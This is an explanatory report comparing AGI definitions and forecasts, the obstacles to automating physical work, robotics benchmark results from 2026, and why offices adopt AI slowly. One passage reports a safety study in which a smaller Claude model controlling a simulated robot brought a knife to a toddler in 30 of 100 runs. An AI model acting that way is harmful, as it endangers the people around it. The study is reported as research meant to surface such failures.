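Andrej Karpathy dislikes most of these definitions. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, he recalled that when OpenAI started, AGI meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, and he still uses that definition. Other people later dropped physical tasks from it. He called this "a pretty major concession" because he guessed that pure knowledge work makes up only 10 to 20 percent of the economy.

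That guess is probably too low. Mowshowitz answered it with a McKinsey estimate that knowledge workers made up 31 percent of American workers in 2010. Dingel and Neiman estimate that people can do 37 percent of jobs from home, and that these jobs account for 46 percent of wages. But Karpathy's complaint applies even at 46 percent, because a definition without physical work would still leave out more than half of wages.

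OpenAI's charter doesn't mention robots, but its definition of AGI may require them. By these figures, if wages measure economic value, an AI that did every job people can do from home would do 46 percent of economically valuable work, which is not "most" of it. To pass half, it would also have to do some of the work in other jobs, though the paperwork of nurses and electricians might be enough. And under Wiebe's loosest cut-off, 59 percent of jobs can be done from home. So whether the charter requires robots depends on how office work is counted. Karpathy's version does require them, because it says "any" task where the charter says "most".

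Patel's broad definition of AGI covers roughly three times as much work as the narrow one, although their thresholds are close, at 98 and 95 percent. Epoch AI estimated that about 34 percent of work tasks can be done remotely, and 95 percent of that is 32 percent of all tasks. Patel uses the narrow definition because he sees a clear path to automating white-collar work, while robotics is slower.

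Apart from robotics, the definitions differ because the broad one counts jobs while the narrow one counts work, and whole jobs are much harder to automate. In Arnon's figures, AI could take over only about 1 percent of jobs entirely, even though it could do nearly all the work in many others. AI could therefore meet Patel's narrow definition while nearly every office still employed people for the remaining 5 percent of the work. If Patel had written "98 percent of white-collar jobs" instead, the date would be later, even though the definition still wouldn't require robots.

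### Most people or the best people

An AI could reach Legg's minimal AGI without being able to replace an accountant, since most people couldn't either. But the standard is also stricter than it sounds. In Legg's proposed test, the system must first pass a large set of typical human mental tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for a task of this kind that it can't do. A single persistent weakness would be enough to fail it. A model that did excellent accounting but couldn't remember last month's conversations might take over much of an accountant's work and still not be minimal AGI.

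Legg's full AGI and Hassabis's AGI are almost the same thing, so their dates are easier to compare. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, Legg's interval puts full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years puts AGI no later than October 2029, so the two cofounders' dates are at least a year apart. However, Legg gave his interval in the earlier interview and may have shortened it since.

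Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten abilities instead of setting a single threshold. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 percent. A straight line through the two scores reaches 100 percent in early 2029. That date is fragile because a lack of progress on one ability would keep the score below 100 percent. The largest weakness was in storing long-term memories, and a system that was perfect at everything else but stored nothing would score 90 percent. An employer would notice that gap within a day, because the system would have to relearn the job every morning.

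### Two forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus combines forecasts from thousands of people. Two of its questions cover the arrival of AGI, one with a definition that requires a robot and one without. Much the same community answers both, so comparing the dates roughly shows how much that requirement matters. Both questions require a single system that can do everything on the list, so a combination of several specialised programs would not count.

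| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for a past chatbot prize, the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | At least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to | At least 90% on average in an exam with questions from many fields |
| Mathematics or programming | Beat 75% of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages | Solve at least 90% of interview-level programming problems with the first answer |
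| Remaining task | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions |
| Median in late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of the probability | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

In a Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the adversarial version, the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, lists the full criteria for the general system.

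The medians are three years and two months apart, but the two lists share no criteria. The general system has to pass as human for two hours with judges who are trying to expose it, and AI may well take longer to reach that point than to be able to build the car. AI companies have little reason to train for the test, because a model that can answer questions on organic chemistry, Portuguese tax law and the rules of cricket would have to hide some of that ability to pass, and businesses don't pay for that.

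The September 2027 date for the weakly general system may partly reflect how long it will take before someone tests a leading model on a 1980s video game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick counted three of the system's four criteria as met in February 2026, leaving only the video game. Three different models had met them, though, so no single model had necessarily met all three. The range begins before the day of the forecast, which suggests that many forecasters thought a suitable system might already exist but had not been tested.

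Comparing the general question with a copy that leaves out the car would isolate the car's effect on the date. Without that comparison, we can still use the forecasts to limit how long the delay could be. A system must meet each of the four criteria to meet them all, so forecasters who give even odds to all four by November 2030 must give at least even odds to the car by then. This suggests that the crowd doesn't expect the robotics requirement to delay AGI beyond about 2030.

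However, that limit applies to assembling a model car from printed instructions, which is very different from repairing a tap in an old house, and a single demonstration is enough. The criteria also demand little in office work. A system could meet all of them and still fail to notice that $23,500 of lawyers' fees had been recorded in the wrong account. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that forecasting sites need criteria someone can check, which narrows the target and probably makes their dates too early.

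The site's median forecast for the wait between weakly general AI and superintelligence was 28 months. Counting from September 2027, superintelligence would arrive in January 2030, ten months before the November 2030 date for a general AI that can build a model car. Only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the question about general AI, and adding medians isn't strictly valid. Still, the comparison suggests that some of the wait until November 2030 comes from the particular tests and not from a lack of intelligence.

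During 2026 the forecast date for a general system moved by about as much as the gap between the two definitions. It was April 2033 in late February, according to Longterm Wiki, and September 2032 in mid-March. By early December, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed 15 April 2030. Nine months of news therefore brought the forecast forward by three years, while the criteria hardly changed. An older version also required at least 75 percent in every subject of the exam. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows that this condition had gone by March, but leading models can probably meet either version of the exam requirement.

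### Every task or every occupation

The largest recorded effect of the definition on the date comes from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from the autumn of 2023. Some were asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others were asked when machines could do the same for every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labor.

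| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2016 figure for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported a 50 percent chance within 122 years. The gap between the task and occupation forecasts was smaller for the earliest plausible dates. In 2023, researchers gave a 10 percent chance that AI could do every task by 2027, and the same chance that it could do every occupation by 2037.

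These dates contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can also do every occupation. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than that point, but its forecast date is 69 years later. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know its cause, but they suggest several possible reasons.

One possible explanation for the later date for occupations is that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" and of mental work when they read "task". The researchers' other answers give this only weak support. Before giving a date for all occupations, they named one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common choices were in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, and in the sciences, with 77. Healthcare had 56 and management 49. Many of the researchers seem to have named jobs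 much like their own. If physical work were the main reason for the late date, one would expect more of them to have named jobs such as plumbing.

Another possible reason is that respondents thought about adoption, although both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". This is easy to believe, because careful readers have made the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's wording.

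The order of the questions may also matter. People who gave a date for all occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time. It is easier to believe that machines will do "every task" than to imagine one doing a specific job such as surgery, which may have led these people to give later dates. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this probably explains only a small part of the 69-year difference.

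The format of the question also changed the answers, even when the definition stayed the same. Half the researchers gave a year for a stated probability, and half gave a probability for a stated year. For machines that can do every task, answers in the first format gave a 50% chance within 17 years, and answers in the second gave a 50% chance within 34. A difference of less than 17 years between two surveys may therefore come from question format alone, rather than from different expectations about AI or robots.

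The researchers were also wrong about which abilities would take longest. In 2023 they expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to solve famous unsolved problems in mathematics in 27. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem less than three years later. Their predicted date for an AI that could do both would have depended on the mathematics in 2023, but would depend on the wiring today.

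### A newer survey without physical tasks

Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" when it described the method. The best recent replacement is the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which answered a question about AGI in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition that excludes physical work completely but is otherwise demanding. A system on the market must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

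The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, said 2047. The 2050 date depends on the panel agreeing this century, and including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't moves the date with even odds to about 2057.

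The definition with no robots therefore has a date about twenty years later than the one with the model car. The forecasts came from different people at different times, but a gap this large shows how much the other conditions can matter. An AI that outperformed most accountants, lawyers and programmers would still fail the panel's definition if it were only average at negotiation. The panel's question also requires recognition, since the event happens only when more than half of the experts agree that it has, which could be years after the first system qualifies.

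The experts were probably too cautious as well. In the same survey, they predicted METR's longest time horizon at 80 percent success for the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, so most of the progress they had expected in eight months happened in three weeks.

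A common definition would settle only part of the disagreement. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared well-known forecasters on roughly one event, when AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. Their forecasts still spread across a chart that runs from 2026 to 2046, with Kokotajlo near the early end and Erdil at the late end. FutureSearch admits that the shared definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. But the forecasters fall in the order one would expect from their disagreement about how quickly AI will speed up its own development, which rewording the question would not resolve.

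### When a definition has several requirements

A definition of AGI that requires several abilities is met only when the last one arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 70 percent chance of doing office work as well as people by a certain year, and robots a 30 percent chance of doing physical work by then. The chance of both depends on how the two outcomes are correlated.

If the office-work and robotics milestones are independent, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percent. If capable robots appear only in futures where AI can also do office work, the chance is 30 percent. It can't be higher, because reaching both milestones can't be more likely than reaching the robotics one. Adding the robotics requirement therefore cuts the forecaster's probability of AGI by that year from 70 percent to 30 percent or less.

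Extending the example over several years shows what this does to the date. All the numbers here are invented.

| By the end of | Office work | Physical work | Both, if independent | Both, if fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 2034 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 30% |
| 2038 | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 2042 | 85% | 60% | 51% | 60% |

The median date is 2030 for office work and 2038 for physical work. The median for achieving both is also 2038 if the two are fully dependent, but almost 2042 if they are independent, because in some futures the robots are ready before the office software. People often use their date for robots as their date for AGI with a body, which is too early unless the two are fully dependent.

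The two milestones are probably closer to fully dependent than to independent. The same chips, investors and research methods help with both, and METR suggests that AGI without a body could lead to general-purpose robots, especially if AI automates robotics research. The degree of dependence also affects how much progress in offices should change a forecast for robots. If AI has reached the office milestone by 2034, a forecaster who thinks the two are independent still gives robots a 30 percent chance by that year, while one who thinks they are fully dependent should raise it to 30/70, or 43 percent.

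The same arithmetic applies to definitions that exclude physical work. If ten mental abilities each have an independent 90 percent chance of reaching the human level by some year, the chance that all ten do is 35 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition includes every mainly non-physical occupation, of which there are hundreds, so a single occupation that is hard for AI, such as psychotherapy or diplomacy, could delay AGI by years under that definition. This probably explains much of why the panel's date is so late. Patel's threshold of 98 percent of jobs is easier to meet because it leaves out the 2 percent that take AI the longest.

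### Why definitions diverge as AI improves

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out that definitions of AGI diverge more as the target gets nearer. When AI could do very little, it didn't qualify under any definition, so nobody needed to choose between them. The choice matters now because AI does some work as well as experts but still fails at many ordinary office tasks. AGI has existed for years by the lowest of Google DeepMind's levels, but it can't exist by Karpathy's definition until machines can do physical work. Some people say that AGI has already arrived, and they could agree with Karpathy on all the facts and differ only on the definition.

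A fixed gap also matters more as the wait gets shorter. In 2020 the Metaculus median for a general system was about 2070, according to Sarma and colleagues. A three-year difference would have changed that fifty-year wait by 6 percent. In late October 2026 the median was ten months away for the weakly general system and four years away for the general one, almost five times as long. A government that wants new rules in place before AGI could have treated the two as the same event in 2020, but not now. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

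The gap between the dates depends on how fast AI improves. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI could go from matching the best AI researchers to dominating experts in almost every kind of mental work within about a year, meeting most of the non-physical definitions in quick succession. If Erdil is right, those dates could be spread over more than a decade, leaving plenty of time to argue about each definition. Definitions that include physical work could be met much later than the others even if AI improves quickly, since better AI research doesn't by itself put robots in kitchens and on building sites.

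## Why is physical work harder to automate than office work?

AI could do sums, play chess and draft contracts before it could load a washing machine, while children learn these things in roughly the opposite order. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults on intelligence tests but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old.

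Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has favored those that did it well. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it. Walking feels easy because the brain has highly developed machinery for it, which works without our noticing. We have almost no machinery for arithmetic, so it feels hard to us and a computer can easily do it better.

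If this is right, people should differ little in the old skills and a lot in the new ones. Nearly every healthy adult can pick up a cup, but few can prove a theorem. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) used language models to score about 19,000 work tasks on how much people differ in their ability to do them and on three other features, including how much training data exists. Management, science and engineering scored as the easiest to automate, and maintenance, farming and construction as the hardest. Because these scores apply the theory, they aren't evidence for it.

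Vision is an exception to the theory that skills which evolved earlier are harder to automate. Eyes are at least as old as hands, yet computers became good at labelling photographs soon after 2012. Robots can also do backflips, which most people can't, but they struggle to hang up a shirt. The age of a skill is therefore only part of the explanation, and it can't be used to predict when machines will catch up. The practical obstacles to automating physical work are easier to measure.

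### The shortage of movement data

Companies trained language models on text that people had already written for other reasons, but nobody had been recording movement in the same way. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the training data of a large model that handles text and images. Training a robot requires video paired with the commands its motors received, and the largest such collection Goldberg knew of held about one year of data.

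Many robots working together had gathered that collection in under a year. At that rate, robots would need 100,000 years to gather as much data as language models have. The time needed depends almost entirely on how fast the rate grows, though. If robots collect one year's worth of data in the first year and double the amount each year, the total passes 100,000 years' worth in the 17th year. If the amount grows tenfold each year, the total passes that mark in the sixth.

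People usually collect the data slowly, by steering a robot by remote control through one short action, such as folding a towel, hundreds of times. Simulation is much faster and works well for flying and walking, but it works badly for handling objects because grip depends on friction and on tiny changes of shape that are very hard to model. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images.

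Goldberg would rather put robots to work on narrow jobs and let them collect data as they go. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. That is far more than the one-year collection, but it all comes from sorting packages, so a robot won't learn to make a bed from it.

### Touch and hands

More video may not be enough to teach robots dexterity. Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several kinds of factory robot, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that companies such as Tesla and Figure are collecting the wrong kind of data, because they film people's hands without recording what the hands feel.

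A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fails to pick up a match from the table and takes four times as long to light one. Engineers spent a century learning to record sound and images so that people could hear and see them elsewhere, and AI later learned from those recordings, but nobody has an equivalent method for recording touch.

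The woman could still light the match without feeling in her fingertips, though more slowly and less surely, at least while she had feeling in the rest of her hand and arm. A robot that relies on cameras might likewise do many household jobs slowly and drop things now and then. Such a robot would meet some definitions of AGI but would be useless to a restaurant.

Robot hands are also fragile. Most working robots still use suction cups or two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. According to Brooks, no one has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry. Brooks sells wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial reason to doubt humanoids, but buyers can check this claim for themselves.

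### Machines, mistakes and unfamiliar rooms

Once a company has trained a language model, it can run thousands of copies on computers it already rents, but each robot needs its own motors, gears and battery, and can be in only one place. Computers became cheap because engineers kept shrinking the parts, but a robot that lifts heavy boxes can't shrink much. Wladawsky-Berger quotes Brooks's estimate that today's machines might be four times as large as they need to be, which would allow at most a fourfold fall in price.

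For now, a robot's hardware may cost less than the AI model that controls it. Suppose a robot costs $60,000 and lasts 12,000 working hours. Its hardware then costs $5 an hour. In one November 2026 test on real robots, the language model in control cost $115 for each finished task, and each finished task took about half an hour, so the model cost about $230 an hour. Model prices tend to fall quickly, so the price of motors and gears will matter more later.

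As with driving, nobody can check a robot's movement before it takes effect, and a robot that falls can injure someone. Scientific American reports that Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot.

A model that behaves well in conversation can also behave badly when it controls a robot. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models on everyday situations, first in writing and then with control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but when controlling the robot, one of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so failure rates in real households would be lower. Much of the bad behaviour came from models misunderstanding their surroundings.

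Homes and workplaces also vary far more than spreadsheets do. A welding robot in a car factory repeats one movement on identical parts, but a plumber sees a different cupboard under every sink. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a specialised robot model was good at 40 simulated kitchen tasks but could not do any of the three new tasks that researchers at Anthropic gave it in kitchens of the same kind.

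### What robots could do in late 2026

Robotics companies choose which attempts to show in their videos, while tests also include the failures. There are many more videos than tests, which is one reason the public and engineers can have such different impressions of robotics.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the details. In a video, robots controlled by Fable 5.2 opened a bottle, sketched a robot and solved a puzzle cube, which shows that the model can do these things at least once.

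In the RoboDojo test, a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Fable 5.2 beat the other general models that used the same software, and most of the AI systems that companies had built specifically for robots. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic ran the test itself, but outside testers have since found large gains too.

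| Test | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Robotics-Sim | Simulated humanoid, ten household and light industrial tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Fable 5.2 in 43 |
| RoboDojo-RC | Real robots, hardest tasks | The best language model fully finished one in ten |
| Robots' Last Exam | Ten scenes from real workplaces, such as making milk tea | GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both scored zero on handling objects |

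The first test is the most informative about housework. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes how each model got five practice attempts at a task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor belt. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and nobody's robot got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. (Moravec would not have been surprised.)

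Results on real robots come from *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a company that tests robot software. Playground also tracks five older tests. The share of their tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent over the next three months. The third test in the table shows how much the models still have to improve. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！* (2026) reports that this test puts the models into jobs such as barista and cashier, and that its makers opened it to the public only on November 28.

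Companies also build general-purpose models specifically for robots. These models usually turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. One of them, π0, led Playground's index in October 2024. Newer ones can cope with some unfamiliar rooms and carry out long tasks, according to Bhamidipaty and colleagues, who cite work by the start-up Physical Intelligence. But GPT-6.2 Astra now outscores π0 at odds of about 100 to 1, and language models hold the top two places in the index. Google has also used its general model Gemini 4 Argon to teach a humanoid to play cornhole, a beanbag-throwing game, though that demonstration is little evidence of how the same robot would do in a kitchen.

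Humanoids have made much less progress in paid work. Scientific American reports that most are still learning in simulators or from people who operate them remotely. Brooks sold thousands of Baxter and Sawyer robots, which he calls humanoids, to factories in the 2010s, but they had no legs, and their simple grippers or suction cups couldn't do most of what a person's hands can do.

Driving is the physical task furthest along in automation. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, with remote staff who help when a car encounters something unfamiliar. Driving is easier to automate than housework because a car only has to touch the road, so it needs no fingers or sense of touch. Roads are also fairly standard, and each trip adds data for later ones. Even so, Karpathy found at Tesla that each additional "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, took about two years.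 A kitchen robot would face the same slow improvement in reliability after it had learned to pick up plates.

### How language models control robots

A language model's success with a robot depends heavily on what it has to control. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues gave models direct control of a simulated arm for tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The models completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of attempts. When the best model, Mythos Preview, could point a cursor at an object and read the object's distance, its success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6 to 32 percent. It had been failing largely because it couldn't locate objects precisely.

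Speed is a separate problem. A legged robot needs about 83 corrections a second to keep its balance, and the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each one, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models worked. A model can avoid this problem by writing a program that makes the fast corrections, or by steering a ready-made walking controller. No model in the July tests got a humanoid to stand up from the floor, and none could guide a real robot dog around an office corridor. One model headed for a glass door because it had seen its target reflected there.

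General and specialised models have different strengths. On familiar kitchen tasks, the specialised model did better alone than with any language model supervising it, because the supervisors overruled good movements. It couldn't do the three new tasks at all on its own, but it succeeded a significant number of times when Mythos Preview supervised it. Combining the two suits real homes, where most movements are routine but often have to be made in unfamiliar situations.

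People can put into words some of the physical skill that AI models lack. In 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a report on a simulated test from October 2026, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When told to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. But all four general models in the test did worse than a specialised one at complex movements such as opening doors and pouring.

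These results weaken Goldberg's argument, which assumed that a general-purpose robot would need about as much movement data as a language model needs text. Language models get most of their knowledge from other data, so they may need far less movement data. It is unclear how much less, because the companies don't disclose how much robot training their models receive. Playground found that GPT-6.2 Astra is much better with robots than its programming skill would predict, and suspects that AI companies have begun to train their models specifically to control robots. Anthropic reports gains even on tasks it never explicitly trained Fable 5.2 to do. Both could be true, since a model that practices with some objects should also get better at handling others.

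If Playground's suspicion is right, part of the recent jump comes from companies starting work on something they had neglected. The first year of such work tends to bring the easiest gains, so a forecaster shouldn't assume every later year will bring as much progress.

### Forecasts for robots

Robot forecasts have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected decades of them, including a Wall Street analyst's 1983 claim that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every household by 2020. The forecasts below are for different events, but it is still useful to compare them with the office-work dates in earlier sections.

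| Date | Office work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AI passes 90% of freelance projects, if the recent trend continues | The best model finishes nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks, if the recent trend continues |
| By 2030 | Patel: AI matches the best experts in every field | Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia: humanoids are "a few-years-away problem" (2025) |
| 2035 or later | Karpathy: agents work like employees | Brooks: first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity |
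| About 2040 | Erdil: full automation | AI researchers surveyed in 2023: machines can wire a new house |

The dates in the two columns are similar, but the robotics events on the right are easier to achieve than the office events. People who expect rapid progress in office work tend to expect it in robotics too, and forecasts differ much more within each column than between them. Brooks's date is for the first humanoid robot that is worth its cost, which could be a slow machine that does one job. Wiring a house is only one of an electrician's skills, and Metaculus's question covers the assembly of a single model car. None of these forecasts is for robots that match people across common manual jobs such as cleaning, cooking and repairs.

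Schaal cites a 2018 poll of people at AI conferences, who gave even odds that AI could automate 90 percent of human tasks by 2043 and 99 percent by 2068. Those dates are probably too late, because the respondents answered before today's language models existed. The poll didn't separate physical tasks from the rest, but respondents expected the move from 90 to 99 percent to take another 25 years.

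Playground's 2027 date needs even more caution. The company measures progress by the odds that the leading system outscores π0. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years and have doubled about every five weeks since September. But more than half of the rating points gained in those last three months came from two models released eight days apart, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Together they added 281 points to the top rating, a fivefold increase in the odds (400 points mean a tenfold increase). At the earlier, slower pace, the best model would finish only about a quarter of the hardest tasks by November 2027.

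Playground's projected fall in cost, from $115 to about $12 per finished task, assumes a higher success rate but no improvement in the speed or price of a single attempt. Each attempt costs about $11.50. If one in ten succeeds, a finished task takes ten attempts on average and costs $115. If nine in ten succeed, it takes 1.1 attempts and costs just under $13. The expected time falls from 30 minutes to about three for the same reason. Faster or cheaper attempts would reduce these figures further.

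### Would better AI close the gap quickly?

People who expect AI to automate its own research often expect robots to follow soon after. The robots hardly change within any one of these tests, so the gains of 2026 must have come mainly from software, which automated researchers would be good at improving. AI already helps with the engineering too. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't connect to a robot dog without help. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that by June 2026, Opus 4.7 did everything on its own that teams of Anthropic employees had managed in the original experiment, about 20 times faster than the fastest team. Those employees weren't roboticists, and Ilie and colleagues add that language models are far from having solved robotics.

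The opposing argument is that building factories, making parts and running physical trials can't be hurried. Brooks expects years of research before anyone has solid laboratory demonstrations of dexterity, and more years before customers get a useful product. *Behold Mythos!* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic was not worried that its strongest model would "dramatically accelerate" robotics research. Anthropic has since released better models.

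The disagreement comes down to how much of the work is physical. If a project needs *R* years of thinking and programming and *P* years of building and testing, and AI makes the first part *s* times faster, it takes

years = *R* ÷ *s* + *P*.

Suppose a good household robot is ten years away at today's pace. If eight of those years are research and AI makes research ten times faster, the robot arrives in 2.8 years. If only two are research, the same speedup means it arrives in 8.2 years, and even instant research would shorten the wait by only two years.

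Showing that a robot is safe takes far longer than showing that it can do a task reliably. To be 95 percent sure that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a company needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At three minutes each, one robot could finish them in just over six days. To be equally sure that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours, the company needs about three million hours without a serious injury. That would take 100 robots running day and night almost three and a half years, or 1,000 robots about four months. A major change to the software might mean starting again.

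Better AI should therefore shorten the wait for a robot that can do the dishes much more than the wait for one that a family can safely leave with a toddler. AI could also speed up work on the toddler-safe robot by designing better simulations or stronger fingers, but people still have to build the robots and run them for all those hours.

Once one robot can do a job, factory output matters most, because replacing workers takes millions of robots. If makers built 100,000 capable robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would need almost seven years to build a total of ten million. An AI company that develops better accounting software can offer it to offices worldwide the same week.

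## If AI can do the work, why do offices change later?

AI software reaches offices much faster than offices change. In late 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, only 18 percent of US firms used AI, according to census figures cited in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Those firms employed 32 percent of workers, so AI use was more common among large companies than small ones.

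Part of the delay comes from what a company has to do before it can rely on a new system. Even once the company relies on it, AI can take over most of the tasks in a job without removing the job. According to employment data up to late 2026, American offices are hiring fewer people, especially beginners, but it is unclear how much of the decline is due to AI.

### What a company has to do first

Suppose a company's lawyer reviews 160 supplier contracts a year. Each review takes ten hours and costs $1,000. A new AI system can do nine hours of that work for $50, and the lawyer spends the tenth hour checking the result, so a review now costs $150.

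To handle a supplier contract well, an AI system needs information that isn't in the contract. The company's lawyer knows which clauses the company always refuses, and remembers that the sales director promised this supplier faster payment. Some of that information is in email archives that the security team may not want to open to an AI agent, and nobody has written the rest down.

The company also needs to know how often the system makes serious mistakes. If a missed clause costs $500,000 and the system misses one in every 200 contracts, the average loss is $2,500 per contract, far more than the $850 saved. To be 95 percent sure the rate is below one in 200, the company has to check about 600 contracts in a row without finding a miss. At 160 a year, that takes almost four years. The AI supplier could finish much sooner by pooling results from many customers, but other companies' contracts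 may be easier. Lawyers miss clauses too, but an outside lawyer usually has insurance, and the company would want a similar guarantee from the AI supplier before it stopped checking.

Faster reviews do little to shorten the whole process. If a contract takes 20 working days from draft to signature, mostly because it waits for the finance department, a director and the supplier, saving nine hours of review cuts that to about 19 days. A bigger gain requires changing who approves what, and several departments have to agree to that.

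The company must also pay to set the system up. If connecting it to the company's records costs $200,000, the savings cover that after 235 contracts, or about a year and a half. A company with ten times as many contracts recovers the cost in under two months, which may help explain why large firms adopted AI first.

Rules and staff can delay adoption even when the savings are obvious. US states generally let only licensed lawyers give clients legal advice. Within a company, the person who knows the most about its contracts has little reason to help with an AI project that could end their job. Resistance can also become political. In a July 2026 talk to AI researchers, Narayanan warned of a stronger backlash if they simply accepted that AI would do much of their work and set no clear boundaries.

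A better model makes checking easier, but it doesn't change the licensing rules or the number of people who must approve a contract. Suleyman's forecast of fully automated office work by August 2027 leaves very little time to change either.

### When most of the tasks go but the job stays

With AI, reviewing 160 contracts takes the lawyer 160 hours a year, a tenth of the previous time. But when a review cost $1,000, the company probably left many of its smaller contracts unread. At $150, it may want those reviewed too.

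| Contracts reviewed per year | Lawyer's hours with AI | Lawyers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 160 | 0.1 |
| 480 | 480 | 0.3 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 1 |
| 3,200 | 3,200 | 2 |

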